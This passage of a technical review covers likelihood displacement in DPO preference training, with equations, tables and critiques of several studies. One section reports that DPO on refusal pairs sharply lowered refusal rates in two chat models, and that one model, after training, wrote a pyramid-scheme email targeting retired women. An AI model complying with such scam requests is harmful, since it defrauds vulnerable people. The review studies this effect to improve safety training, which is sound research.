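Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one (for example, if they mean the same thing) and catastrophic if they are much worse (for example, if they mean the opposite). The formula does not distinguish the two cases, because it contains only the chosen responses and the loss.

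Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, because few responses are correct. That seems too strong for worked solutions, because a model can write the same correct reasoning in many ways, so probability could move from one correct solution to another.

### Training on "No" and getting "Yes"

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest case of displacement by training models on single prompts with one-token answers. The prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement about ends justifying means. In a 2025 talk, they gave the example that doing bad things is sometimes necessary to achieve important goals.

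Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model with one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, with answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. They repeated this with ten random prompts and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the remaining runs.

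| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

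When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other forms of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant something else.

The harmful shift was sometimes brief. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and the three tokens that had gained most did not include any form of "yes" in any run.

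The table shows falls from a peak during training, whereas the formal definition compares the model before and after training. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was more probable after 100 steps than before DPO, so those rows don't meet the definition if step 100 counts as the end. The average gain was 0.18 for OLMo-1B with "Yes" over "No", and between 0.71 and 0.86 for both Gemma-2B rows and for Llama-3-8B with "Sure" over "Yes".

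An evaluator who scores only the last checkpoint could miss large shifts in probability. In one run, Razin and colleagues trained the Llama-3-8B base model, without SFT, to prefer "Sure" over "Yes". The probability of "Sure" rose by 0.88 in the first five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on forms of "certain". At step 100, it was back on "Sure". Swings this large may occur only when a model is trained repeatedly on one prompt, but they are another reason to measure at regular intervals.

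### How an opposite word can gain

The logit of each token $z$ is the inner product of a vector $W_z$ for that token and the internal state $h$. When both answers are single tokens, the log-probability gap between them is

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \langle W_w - W_l,\, h\rangle$$

Training widens this gap partly by moving $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which also changes the logit of every other token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels most of their common meaning, and moving $h$ in the remaining direction may raise the logit of an unrelated or opposite word.

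In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number in each vector stands for agreement. "Yes" has the vector (2, 1), "No" has (−2, 1), and the more emphatic "Never" has (−3, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), which points towards agreement. Suppose training moves $h$ by half of this difference.

| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
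| Change in logit | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability after | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Change in log-probability | +1.53 | −0.47 | −1.47 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most of the probability that "No" lost. The example leaves out the change to the token vectors, which raises the logit of "No" and can outweigh the effect shown here. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token cannot lose probability in this single-token setting if $h$ stays fixed. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect for a model with a fixed $h$, so Razin and colleagues doubt that it alone explains displacement.

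In all six rows of the earlier table, the difference between the two real token vectors had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's vector than parallel to it. For Gemma-2B with "No" and "Never", the perpendicular component had length 3.14 and the parallel component only 0.16. This fits the explanation but doesn't predict which words will gain probability.

### The refusal experiment

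Razin and colleagues next trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, and used 85 per cent of them for training. They built the pairs as follows:

1. The model in training wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.
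3. If the labels differed, the refusal became the chosen response.
4. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. One prompt was a request for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused in both answers, in slightly different words, and offered to help with something else, but after DPO it wrote the email.

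One epoch of DPO with β = 0.1 had the following effect on the training prompts:

| Model | Refusal rate before (%) | Refusal rate after (%) | Δchosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5 | 54.8 | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 | −48.1 |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training did not aim to make the model helpful, so that goal can't explain the drop. Using on-policy pairs did not prevent the damage, although Ren and Sutherland's account of squeezing suggests they should be safer than off-policy pairs.

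Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest at which the loss ended lower than it began. That rate was 50 times the one in their single-token experiments, so a lower rate might have done less harm. They don't claim that DPO generally has this effect, and they point to its success in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, chosen responses lost probability and refusal rates dropped. The drop is easy to understand for pairs with two refusals, because DPO directly lowers the probability of one of them. It is more puzzling for pairs with two non-refusals, because lowering the probability of compliant answers would have produced more refusals if probability always moved towards the opposite meaning. The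 lost probability apparently went to other compliant answers.

### The CHES score

For responses with many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the internal states that the model produces while reading the two responses. Let $h_{w,k}$ be the state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h_{l,k}$ the same for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

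$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_k h_{w,k}, \quad H_l = \sum_k h_{l,k}$$

The inner product measures how closely the states of the two responses align, and the squared length measures how much the chosen response's states overlap with themselves. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability.

This is the first-order formula for the chosen response in summarisation runs, with the sign reversed and sums of internal states in place of gradients. If the chosen and rejected responses have similar states, an update that changes those states to make the rejected response less likely will also affect the chosen one.

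The derivation assumes that training can change each internal state freely. It also multiplies each inner product between two states by a coefficient that depends on the model's prediction errors at those two positions. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, over 69 per cent of these coefficients were positive, and they set all of them to 1. This approximation is rough, so the score needs support from experiments.

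The CHES score predicted changes in probability on UltraFeedback, in the same experiment in which edit distance failed as a warning sign. For each model, ranking the five subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by change in Δchosen. Chosen responses gained probability in subsets with low scores and lost a lot in those with high scores. Comparing only the final states of the two responses did not predict these changes. Tests with IPO and with a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, had similar results.

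However, the score partly measures length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99 per cent of the inner products between states were positive on UltraFeedback, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. In one high-scoring pair, the chosen and rejected responses had 210 and 425 tokens respectively, while in a low-scoring pair they had 508 and 16. Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with the useful baseline of difference in length. For the refusal data, they used a version of the score that replaces the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$ with averages over tokens.

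Even an accurate CHES score predicts only how far the chosen response's probability will fall. For responses longer than one token, the theory gives no general way to tell whether the responses that gain probability will be benign or harmful.

### Filtering compared with an SFT term

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies for the loss of refusals. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss, kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or trained on "gold" pairs, in which human raters had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal.

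| Training | Δchosen, Gemma-2B-IT | Δchosen, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, and more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Of the two remedies that used the original pairs, filtering improved refusals more, although the filtered run's chosen responses lost a great deal of probability. The SFT term raised Δchosen but improved refusals less, even though Razin and colleagues tuned its weight for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. Ranking these runs by Δchosen would have put the filtered run next to the one that sharply reduced refusals.

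The success of filtering doesn't establish that CHES found the right pairs, because the filtered run also involved far less training. Five per cent of the training data is only about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, while the full dataset fills nearly 12 batches. Less training alone would explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. A run on 18 random pairs would have shown how much the selection mattered.

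A simpler filter that discarded pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals might also have worked. These pairs tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and the judge had already labelled every answer, so this filter would have been an easy baseline.

Later work gives less support for filtering outside safety training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) applied the CHES filter to UltraFeedback and measured general alignment with two scores. Both were lower when the filter kept half the pairs (6.16 and 11.93) than when it kept 90 per cent (8.13 and 13.91). The paper's own method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs and scored higher than either filtered run. It also doesn't need the CHES calculation, which took 50 minutes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a pair unsuitable for a margin-based loss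 can still contain useful information.

### Finding out which responses gained

Δchosen is especially hard to interpret in refusal training because a model can refuse in many ways. Let $R$ be the set of all refusals of a prompt $x$. If the chosen response $y_w$ is a refusal, its log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) = \log P(R \mid x) + \log P(y_w \mid x, R)$$

The first part is the log-probability that the model refuses, which is what matters for safety. The second is the log-probability that it gives this particular refusal when it does refuse, and a change there is usually harmless. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent on every prompt, the first part would have changed by only −0.8, while Δchosen was −48.1. The rate actually varies between prompts, and those where refusals nearly vanished would contribute much more. But the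 filtered run suggests that changes in wording alone can lower Δchosen a lot, because the log-probability of its chosen responses fell by 27.7 while refusals became more common.

An evaluator can't tell from Δmargin whether the model ends up refusing or complying, because the rejected response's log-probability can fall further than the chosen one's in either case. The evaluator needs to measure responses outside the pair.

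The easiest way to see where lost probability goes is to score probe responses of opposite meaning. With one-token answers, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of all the forms of "yes" and all the forms of "no". For longer answers, it helps to score several typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, since the first few words often determine whether the model refuses or complies. If every refusal began with "I can't" and every other answer with "Sure", the fall in refusals to 33.4 per cent would move the log-probability of "I can't" from −0.30 to −1.10 and that of "Sure" from −1.36 to −0.41. Real models have many more openings, and some answers start with a warning and then comply, so a small set of probes can miss the change.

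The evaluator can sample each checkpoint's answers to the same prompts and have a judge label them, which avoids guessing how refusals will be worded. The share of refusals directly estimates $P(R \mid x)$, averaged over the prompts. With one answer to each of the 65 or so test prompts, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse like Llama-3-8B-Instruct's but not a drop of 3 points.

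*MCP Safety Training* (2025) illustrates why it helps to sample several responses per prompt. The study used DPO on 4,410 pairs to train models to refuse attacks disguised as harmless requests to use software tools. Refusals improved for most of the models, so DPO refusal training doesn't always backfire. But the best DPO-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, still failed to refuse two-thirds of the attacks under the study's strict measure. Across models, the average refusal rate after DPO was 3.83 times the strict rate, so a model can look fairly safe on average and still comply with many attacks on some attempts.

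A behavioural test should also include harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately across SFT checkpoints, and reports both rates for its DPO models. If both rates rise, the model may only have become more reluctant to answer.

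## Likelihood compared with win rates

A refusal test has a clear right answer, but most preference training aims more broadly at answers that people like better, and its success is usually measured by win rate. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tracked the log-probability of chosen responses and the quality of generated answers during training in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The checkpoints with the highest chosen log-probability or the widest margin did not produce the best answers.

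### Fixed text and generated text

For a single prompt, the win rate against an opponent is

$$W = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; P(y \text{ beats the opponent's answer})$$

A win rate weights each response by how often the model writes it, whereas Δchosen gives every chosen response equal weight. If a chosen response's log-probability rises from −80 to −60, the response becomes nearly 500 million times as probable, but its probability is still only about one in 10²⁶, so the direct effect on the win rate is negligible. The two measures are connected only because an update that raises this response's probability may also raise the probability of similar responses that the model does write.

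In an invented example, a judge prefers a good answer to the opponent's answer 70 per cent of the time, and prefers a bad answer to the opponent's 30 per cent of the time. The chosen response is good and the rejected one is bad, but the model almost never writes either.

| | Reference | Checkpoint C | Checkpoint D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen response | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Probability of the rejected response | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
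| Probability of other good answers | 0.490 | 0.794 | 0.179 |
| Probability of other bad answers | 0.490 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Δchosen | 0 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Δmargin | 0 | +1.61 | +3.00 |
| Win rate (%) | 50 | 62 | 38 |

Checkpoint D has the higher Δchosen, the wider margin and the lower DPO loss, but it writes much worse answers.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, use this kind of mismatch to explain why a lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate. They add that sampling the pairs from the current model would not fully solve the problem, because the loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the labels, not how often the model writes preferred answers.

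They also prove that only a win rate, possibly with the preference probabilities rescaled, meets two requirements. First, if a model always writes the same answer, its score must rise with the probability that people prefer that answer. Second, if a model is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores. Log-probability fails the second requirement. Suppose one model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. An equal mixture of the two has a log-probability of −0.80, but the average of their log-probabilities is −3.51.

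Zhang and Ranganath conclude that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter on preference data alone. Their conclusion holds only if you accept both requirements. A developer who worries about rare harmful answers might reject the second, because averaging lets many good answers make up for a few terrible ones.

### Tracking Command R during training

Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of over 100,000 pairs that includes conversations in several languages, code and safety examples. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between a pair's two log-probabilities once it is large enough. Their hinge loss also includes a term that favours keeping the chosen response's log-probability above its reference level.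 They tried six settings of each loss's main parameter and trained for one epoch.

They scored held-out chosen and rejected responses by mean log-probability per token, without subtracting the reference model's score. For runs that start from the same model, subtracting it would shift every value by the same amount, so chosen log-probability ranks checkpoints in the same order as a per-token Δchosen.

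To measure quality, they had each checkpoint answer 433 prompts and compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models. A private reward model scored both answers, and the win probability was the sigmoid of the difference in scores. Unlike a win rate, this depends on how large the difference is. If a model's answer scores 0.1 higher on every prompt, its win rate is 100 per cent but its win probability is 52.5 per cent.

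Win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo did not rise steadily with the chosen log-probability. A quadratic curve fitted the points better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by about 24 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26 per cent for the 35-billion-parameter one. These gains are large for one extra coefficient, even though a quadratic can never fit worse than a line, but each run contributed several points, so the points aren't independent evidence.

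The margin was no better as a guide. Under DPO and IPO, the runs with the largest margins often lost win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch on UltraFeedback. Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against the chosen and rejected log-probabilities together. The best checkpoints were often in the middle of the plot. If a high chosen and a low rejected log-probability were what mattered, the best checkpoint would lie on the frontier, where no other checkpoint does better on one without doing worse on the other. Pushing a likelihood measure further in the desired direction eventually makes the answers worse, a pattern Shi and colleagues call likelihood over-optimisation.

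These results come from one family of models and one automatic judge. The prompts, the judge and the 7-billion-parameter model are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

### The added likelihood term and answer length

Shi and colleagues also tested DPO with an added likelihood term on the chosen response, using three values of β and four weights for the term. The win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on the chosen log-probability, but when the term raised that log-probability, the answers could get better or worse. A developer can therefore use the term to set the chosen log-probability, but still has to find the right level.

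Automatic judges often favour long answers, so models with a lower chosen log-probability may have scored better because they wrote more. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the chosen log-probability and the average length of generated answers (−0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger). This makes length an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The test detects only a straight-line relation, and the p-value for the larger model implies only about 50 points, too few to exclude a moderate correlation.

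The paper attributes this to the diversity of the models' outputs. Within each method, runs with a lower chosen log-probability produced more varied wording across prompts, which early in training was associated with a higher win probability. However, models with a higher chosen log-probability scored better on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of general-knowledge questions.

Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, which compares words with a short reference answer. When asked where Dakar is, a model that answered "Senegal" got 100 per cent, while one that correctly described Dakar as Senegal's capital on the Atlantic coast got 8.7. But the trend was similar when GPT-4o judged the NaturalQuestions answers for correctness, so brevity doesn't explain all of the advantage.

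### Two warning signs from the next-token distribution

A moderate fall in chosen log-probability can accompany better answers, so a developer needs to know when the fall is too large. Shi and colleagues propose watching the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the ten have similar probabilities, and their total probability. The invented example below uses the top three tokens instead of ten, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one before computing the entropy.

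| | Start | Broader | Taken over | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token from the chosen response | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second token | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Third token | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability of the chosen response's token | −0.22 | −0.80 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| Entropy of the top three (bits) | 0.88 | 1.37 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
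| Total probability of the top three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The chosen response's token steadily loses probability from the first column to the third. Entropy rises while the other tokens catch up, then falls once one of them dominates. Shi and colleagues treat this reversal as the main warning sign. In the last column, entropy is high, but a quarter of the probability has moved to tokens outside the top three. With a real vocabulary, this makes the model more likely to produce odd tokens, such as a word in another language.

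Both signals add information missing from the four quantities. Δchosen shows only that the chosen response's tokens have lost probability. Entropy helps to show whether a few other tokens have gained it, and the total probability shows whether it has spread into the long tail. Scoring the chosen responses already requires the model's full next-token distribution, so both signals need almost no extra computation. Neither shows whether the tokens that gained probability are any good, and neither replaces Δothers, which covers different text.

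The evidence for entropy as a signal is fairly good. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, entropy and win probability often turned at about the same time. With the 35-billion model on the private dataset, both dropped after about 500 steps in the most extreme runs. The evidence for the total probability of the top ten tokens is much thinner, because it comes from the hinge runs of the 7-billion model on UltraFeedback. On the private dataset, this total did not fall with either model.

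Shi and colleagues call the two signals reliable, but they read them from the curves of completed runs. They suggest stopping when entropy drops below a threshold, but they did not choose a threshold using some runs and test it on others. Anyone trying this should also check the entropy scale, because the printed formula uses base-2 logarithms, which give 3.32 for ten equally likely tokens, while a footnote puts the maximum at 1.

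### Ranking accuracy near and far from the reference model

Another way to judge a model on fixed responses is to measure how often it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this share the ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Unlike the accuracy in TRL's logs, it does not involve the reference model.

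Ranking accuracy is surprisingly low. After DPO, the chat model Zephyr-7B ranked 42 per cent of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by summed log-probability, and 54 per cent by average log-probability per token. Chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their summed log-probability.

DPO has trouble correcting such rankings. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is higher by $c$ for the rejected response. The ranking is then correct only if the margin change $m$ reaches $c$, so the loss must satisfy

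$$\ell \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With β = 0.1 and $c$ = 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007 for a wrongly ranked pair to flip, and by then the pair has almost stopped influencing the model. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked training pairs had flipped by the time validation loss was lowest.

They then compared ranking accuracy with win rate over one epoch of DPO. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 500 training prompts at successive checkpoints. While the weights were close to their starting values, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still improving, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed a problem.

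In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained nine models, each with the reference model's part of the DPO margin multiplied by a different factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate agreed better when the factor was large, which again suggests that fixed responses are a better guide to win rate while the reference model still strongly constrains training.

Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margin too far damages writing skills the model learned in its original training. That is plausible, but they tested the link with win rate on only one model and one dataset. With 500 answers, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the exact turning point is uncertain. They also measured distance in the model's weights, which is hard to compare between models.

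### DPO-Shift and the price of a higher chosen probability

*DPO-Shift* offers some evidence for keeping chosen responses more probable. Like ACPO, the method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, but the developer sets $f$, or a schedule for it, in advance.

The paper proves a trade-off by comparing one step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same model. With the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ and the coefficient $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ from the summarisation analysis, the weight on the rejected response drops from $c$ to $fc$. To first order, the differences from DPO are

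$$\text{chosen: } \eta c(1-f)\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \qquad \text{margin: } \eta c(1-f)\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The chosen response's log-probability ends higher than under DPO if the inner product is positive, and the margin ends smaller if the inner product is less than $\|g_l\|^2$. In the earlier two-parameter example where both log-probabilities fell, setting $f$ = 0.9 reduces the chosen response's fall from 0.04 to 0.031 and the margin's growth from 0.04 to 0.032.

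The proof assumes that $c$ is the same for both losses, which is exactly true only at the start of training. At the invented checkpoint A, $c$ would be 0.02 under DPO and 0.04 with $f$ = 0.5. The conditions also do not hold for every pair. For Llama-3-8B after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs, so reducing $f$ would not help the chosen response in this way for more than a quarter of them. According to the main text, the second bracket was negative for 81.7 per cent of the pairs. An appendix gives the same share as positive, but this is probably a mistake, because the average was strongly negative.

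The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10, with GPT-4o as the judge. Lower values of $f$ give the chosen responses a higher probability.

| Training on UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO (f = 1) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

The lowest value of $f$ did clearly worse than DPO for both models. A moderate reduction helped Llama but not Qwen. Of the 16 settings, including schedules that change $f$ during training, 7 beat DPO on Llama and 3 on Qwen. The best of 16 scores will look good partly by luck, so this is weak evidence for the method.

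*DPO-Shift* also reports a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out chosen responses with $f$ = 0.95, compared with 19.0 for DPO, and presents this as a further advantage. But perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token, so this result shows only that the method raised the log-probability of chosen responses, as it was designed to do. The difference in log-probability is about 1.4 per token, or nearly 290 for a 200-token response. The method with $f$ = 0.95 still did not beat DPO on MT-Bench with either model.

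In a separate win-rate test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually rated DPO-Shift's answers above DPO's when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judge's prompt included the dataset's reference answer and told it to consider which response was closer to that answer in meaning. This favours a method that keeps the model close to the chosen responses, just as the instructions given to Gemini favoured ACPO. The test would have been fairer without the reference answer.

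### A broader distribution and different abilities

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that a fall in chosen log-probability can be part of learning to follow instructions. They define a differential information distribution, which describes what training has changed. It gives each possible response a weight in proportion to the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

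$$q(y) = \frac{e^{d(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{d(y')}}$$

This uses the same $d(y)$ as the four quantities, but over all possible responses instead of a short list. Won and colleagues expect $q$ to have higher entropy than the reference model when training spreads probability more broadly. Chosen responses would then lose probability, because they tend to be ones to which the reference model already assigns high probability. If $q$ has lower entropy, Won and colleagues expect training to have concentrated the distribution.

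The argument is qualitative, and a simple case contradicts it. If training raises every reference probability to the power of 1.5 and rescales the results, the model becomes more peaked. But $q$ is then proportional to the square root of the reference probabilities, so it is flatter than the reference model, and the entropy test would wrongly indicate a broader distribution.

The entropy estimates are also inconsistent. For Mistral-7B on the instruction dataset Magpie-Pro, Won and colleagues estimate the entropy of $q$ at 694 to 882 nats by fitting a separate model to the preferences, but at 236 to 426 nats from the trained DPO models. In their theory, the two sets of estimates should match once DPO has converged. They estimate the reference model's entropy at 418 nats. Assuming both experiments used the same reference model, the first set supports their explanation, but most of the second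 set does not.

Their comparison of actual abilities does not depend on these estimates. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO and with DPO-PG, a variant that raises the chosen response's log-probability while lowering the rejected one's or holding it steady. The table shows results on two tests of open-ended answers. For DPO, it gives the range over four values of β.

| Training data | Method | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | WildBench Elo rating |
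|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro | DPO | 18.5 to 23.4 | 1,142 to 1,147 |
| Magpie-Pro | DPO-PG | 19.6 | 1,130 |
| Magpie-G27 | DPO | 25.4 to 30.0 | 1,137 to 1,149 |
| Magpie-G27 | DPO-PG | 24.0 | 1,130 |

DPO did better in nearly every comparison, although DPO-PG beat one of the four DPO runs on Arena-Hard. DPO-PG had the higher mean reciprocal rank across eight question-answering benchmarks, including GSM8K. This measure reflects how often a method came first or second, but not by how much. Won and colleagues found similar trends with Gemma-2-9B.

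### Different regimes and one open disagreement

Most of these results are consistent with each other after accounting for the task and the stage of training. In both the Command R and the Mistral experiments, a lower chosen log-probability accompanied better open-ended answers and a higher one accompanied better factual answers. Pang and colleagues' large gain on GSM8K from adding a likelihood term also fits, because a mathematics problem has one correct final answer. An open-ended request has many good answers, so a model that moves away from the chosen one can easily produce another good one.

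The DPO-Shift scores are consistent with this. On Llama, plain DPO may have let the chosen log-probability fall too far, and $f$ = 0.5 may have kept it too high, so the best level would be in between, as with Command R. Chen and colleagues also found that agreement between fixed responses and generated answers tends to break down as training moves away from the reference model.

Researchers disagree about how DPO changes the distribution. Won and colleagues think it spreads probability more broadly, whereas Ren and Sutherland saw the top token become more dominant. The entropy curves of Shi and colleagues suggest that both can happen in one run, with probability first spreading and then concentrating. But Ren and Sutherland trained much smaller models for up to eight epochs, and Won and colleagues estimated entropy over whole responses instead of single tokens. Measuring both kinds of entropy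 at every checkpoint of the same run would help settle the disagreement.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss. They also think the mismatch between loss and win rate explains why stopping DPO after a single epoch can help even without signs of overfitting. Their case rests on theory and earlier results, since their own experiments compared training methods, not rules for picking a checkpoint.

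Zhang and Ranganath also trained Pythia-2.8B with reinforcement learning in 72 configurations, using objectives that score the model's own answers. Runs with a better training loss tended to have a higher win rate, and the reported p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.45. This suggests that a loss computed on generated answers can be somewhat informative about win rate, but is far from a substitute for a judge.

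Judging every checkpoint requires many answers and can overstate how good the best one is. One epoch on UltraFeedback with a checkpoint every 50 steps, as in the Command R runs, gives 39 checkpoints, so testing them all on 433 prompts would require about 17,000 answers. A win rate from 433 answers has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 39 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the highest win rate would look about 5 points better than it was. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the errors partly shared, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

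It makes more sense to use the quick measurements to narrow the choice. A developer can score every checkpoint on fixed responses and pick about five candidates, including some from before and after any turning point in entropy or Δchosen. Judging these takes about 2,200 answers. The winner then needs a second test on new prompts, because its first score is probably too high. If the model must also answer factual questions, the candidates need a separate accuracy test, since the checkpoint with the best open-ended answers may not be the most accurate.

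## Four numbers as a health test: the Gate-DPO study of 2026

Most studies of preference optimisation track one or two of the four quantities. Mouiche and Bahi first published *Gradient-Gated DPO* in May 2026, and their revised version reports all four for the same training runs. They treat the numbers as a test of healthy training, in which Δchosen should be positive and Δothers close to zero. Standard DPO fails this test on a small model, and their modified loss, Gate-DPO, passes it. It is much less certain that passing the test makes the model's answers better.

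### The protocol and the main result

Mouiche and Bahi started from an SFT checkpoint of Pythia-410M and trained it for five epochs on 5,001 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, with four pairs per batch. They then scored a probe set, modelled on Ren and Sutherland's, under both the SFT checkpoint and the trained model. They sorted the responses into three groups: the chosen answer with its rewritings and the model's own earlier answer, the rejected answer with its rewritings, and five unrelated texts. For a question about how to play horseshoes, for example, one unrelated text was a remark about chicken stock.

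The revised version has these results for Pythia-410M:

| Loss | Δmargin | Δchosen | Δrejected | Δothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

Standard DPO produced the wider margin, but it lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 11.90, which makes a chosen answer about 150,000 times less probable. The unrelated texts fell even further than the rejected answers, although nothing in the loss pushed them down. With the gate, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose slightly and that of the unrelated texts hardly changed.

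The two models are at different stages, though, so the fair comparison is between checkpoints with equal margins. DPO must have passed through a margin of about 8.48 on its way to 14.45, and in Ren and Sutherland's runs the log-probabilities of the chosen answers rose at first and fell only later. If all the quantities had changed in proportion to the margin, DPO would have had a Δchosen of −7.0 and a Δothers of −16.2 at 8.48, still far worse than Gate-DPO, but this estimate is rough because the curves aren't straight lines.

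Ren and Sutherland took their probe prompts from the training set. If Mouiche and Bahi did the same, Δchosen and Δrejected measure changes on pairs the model trained on, and held-out pairs might behave differently.

### How the gate works

The gate weakens the push on a rejected response once that response has become improbable. For a rejected response of $T$ tokens, the sequence-level version computes

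$$s = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, τ is the threshold and α controls how sharply the gate closes. The loss for a pair is then

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - g\,d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

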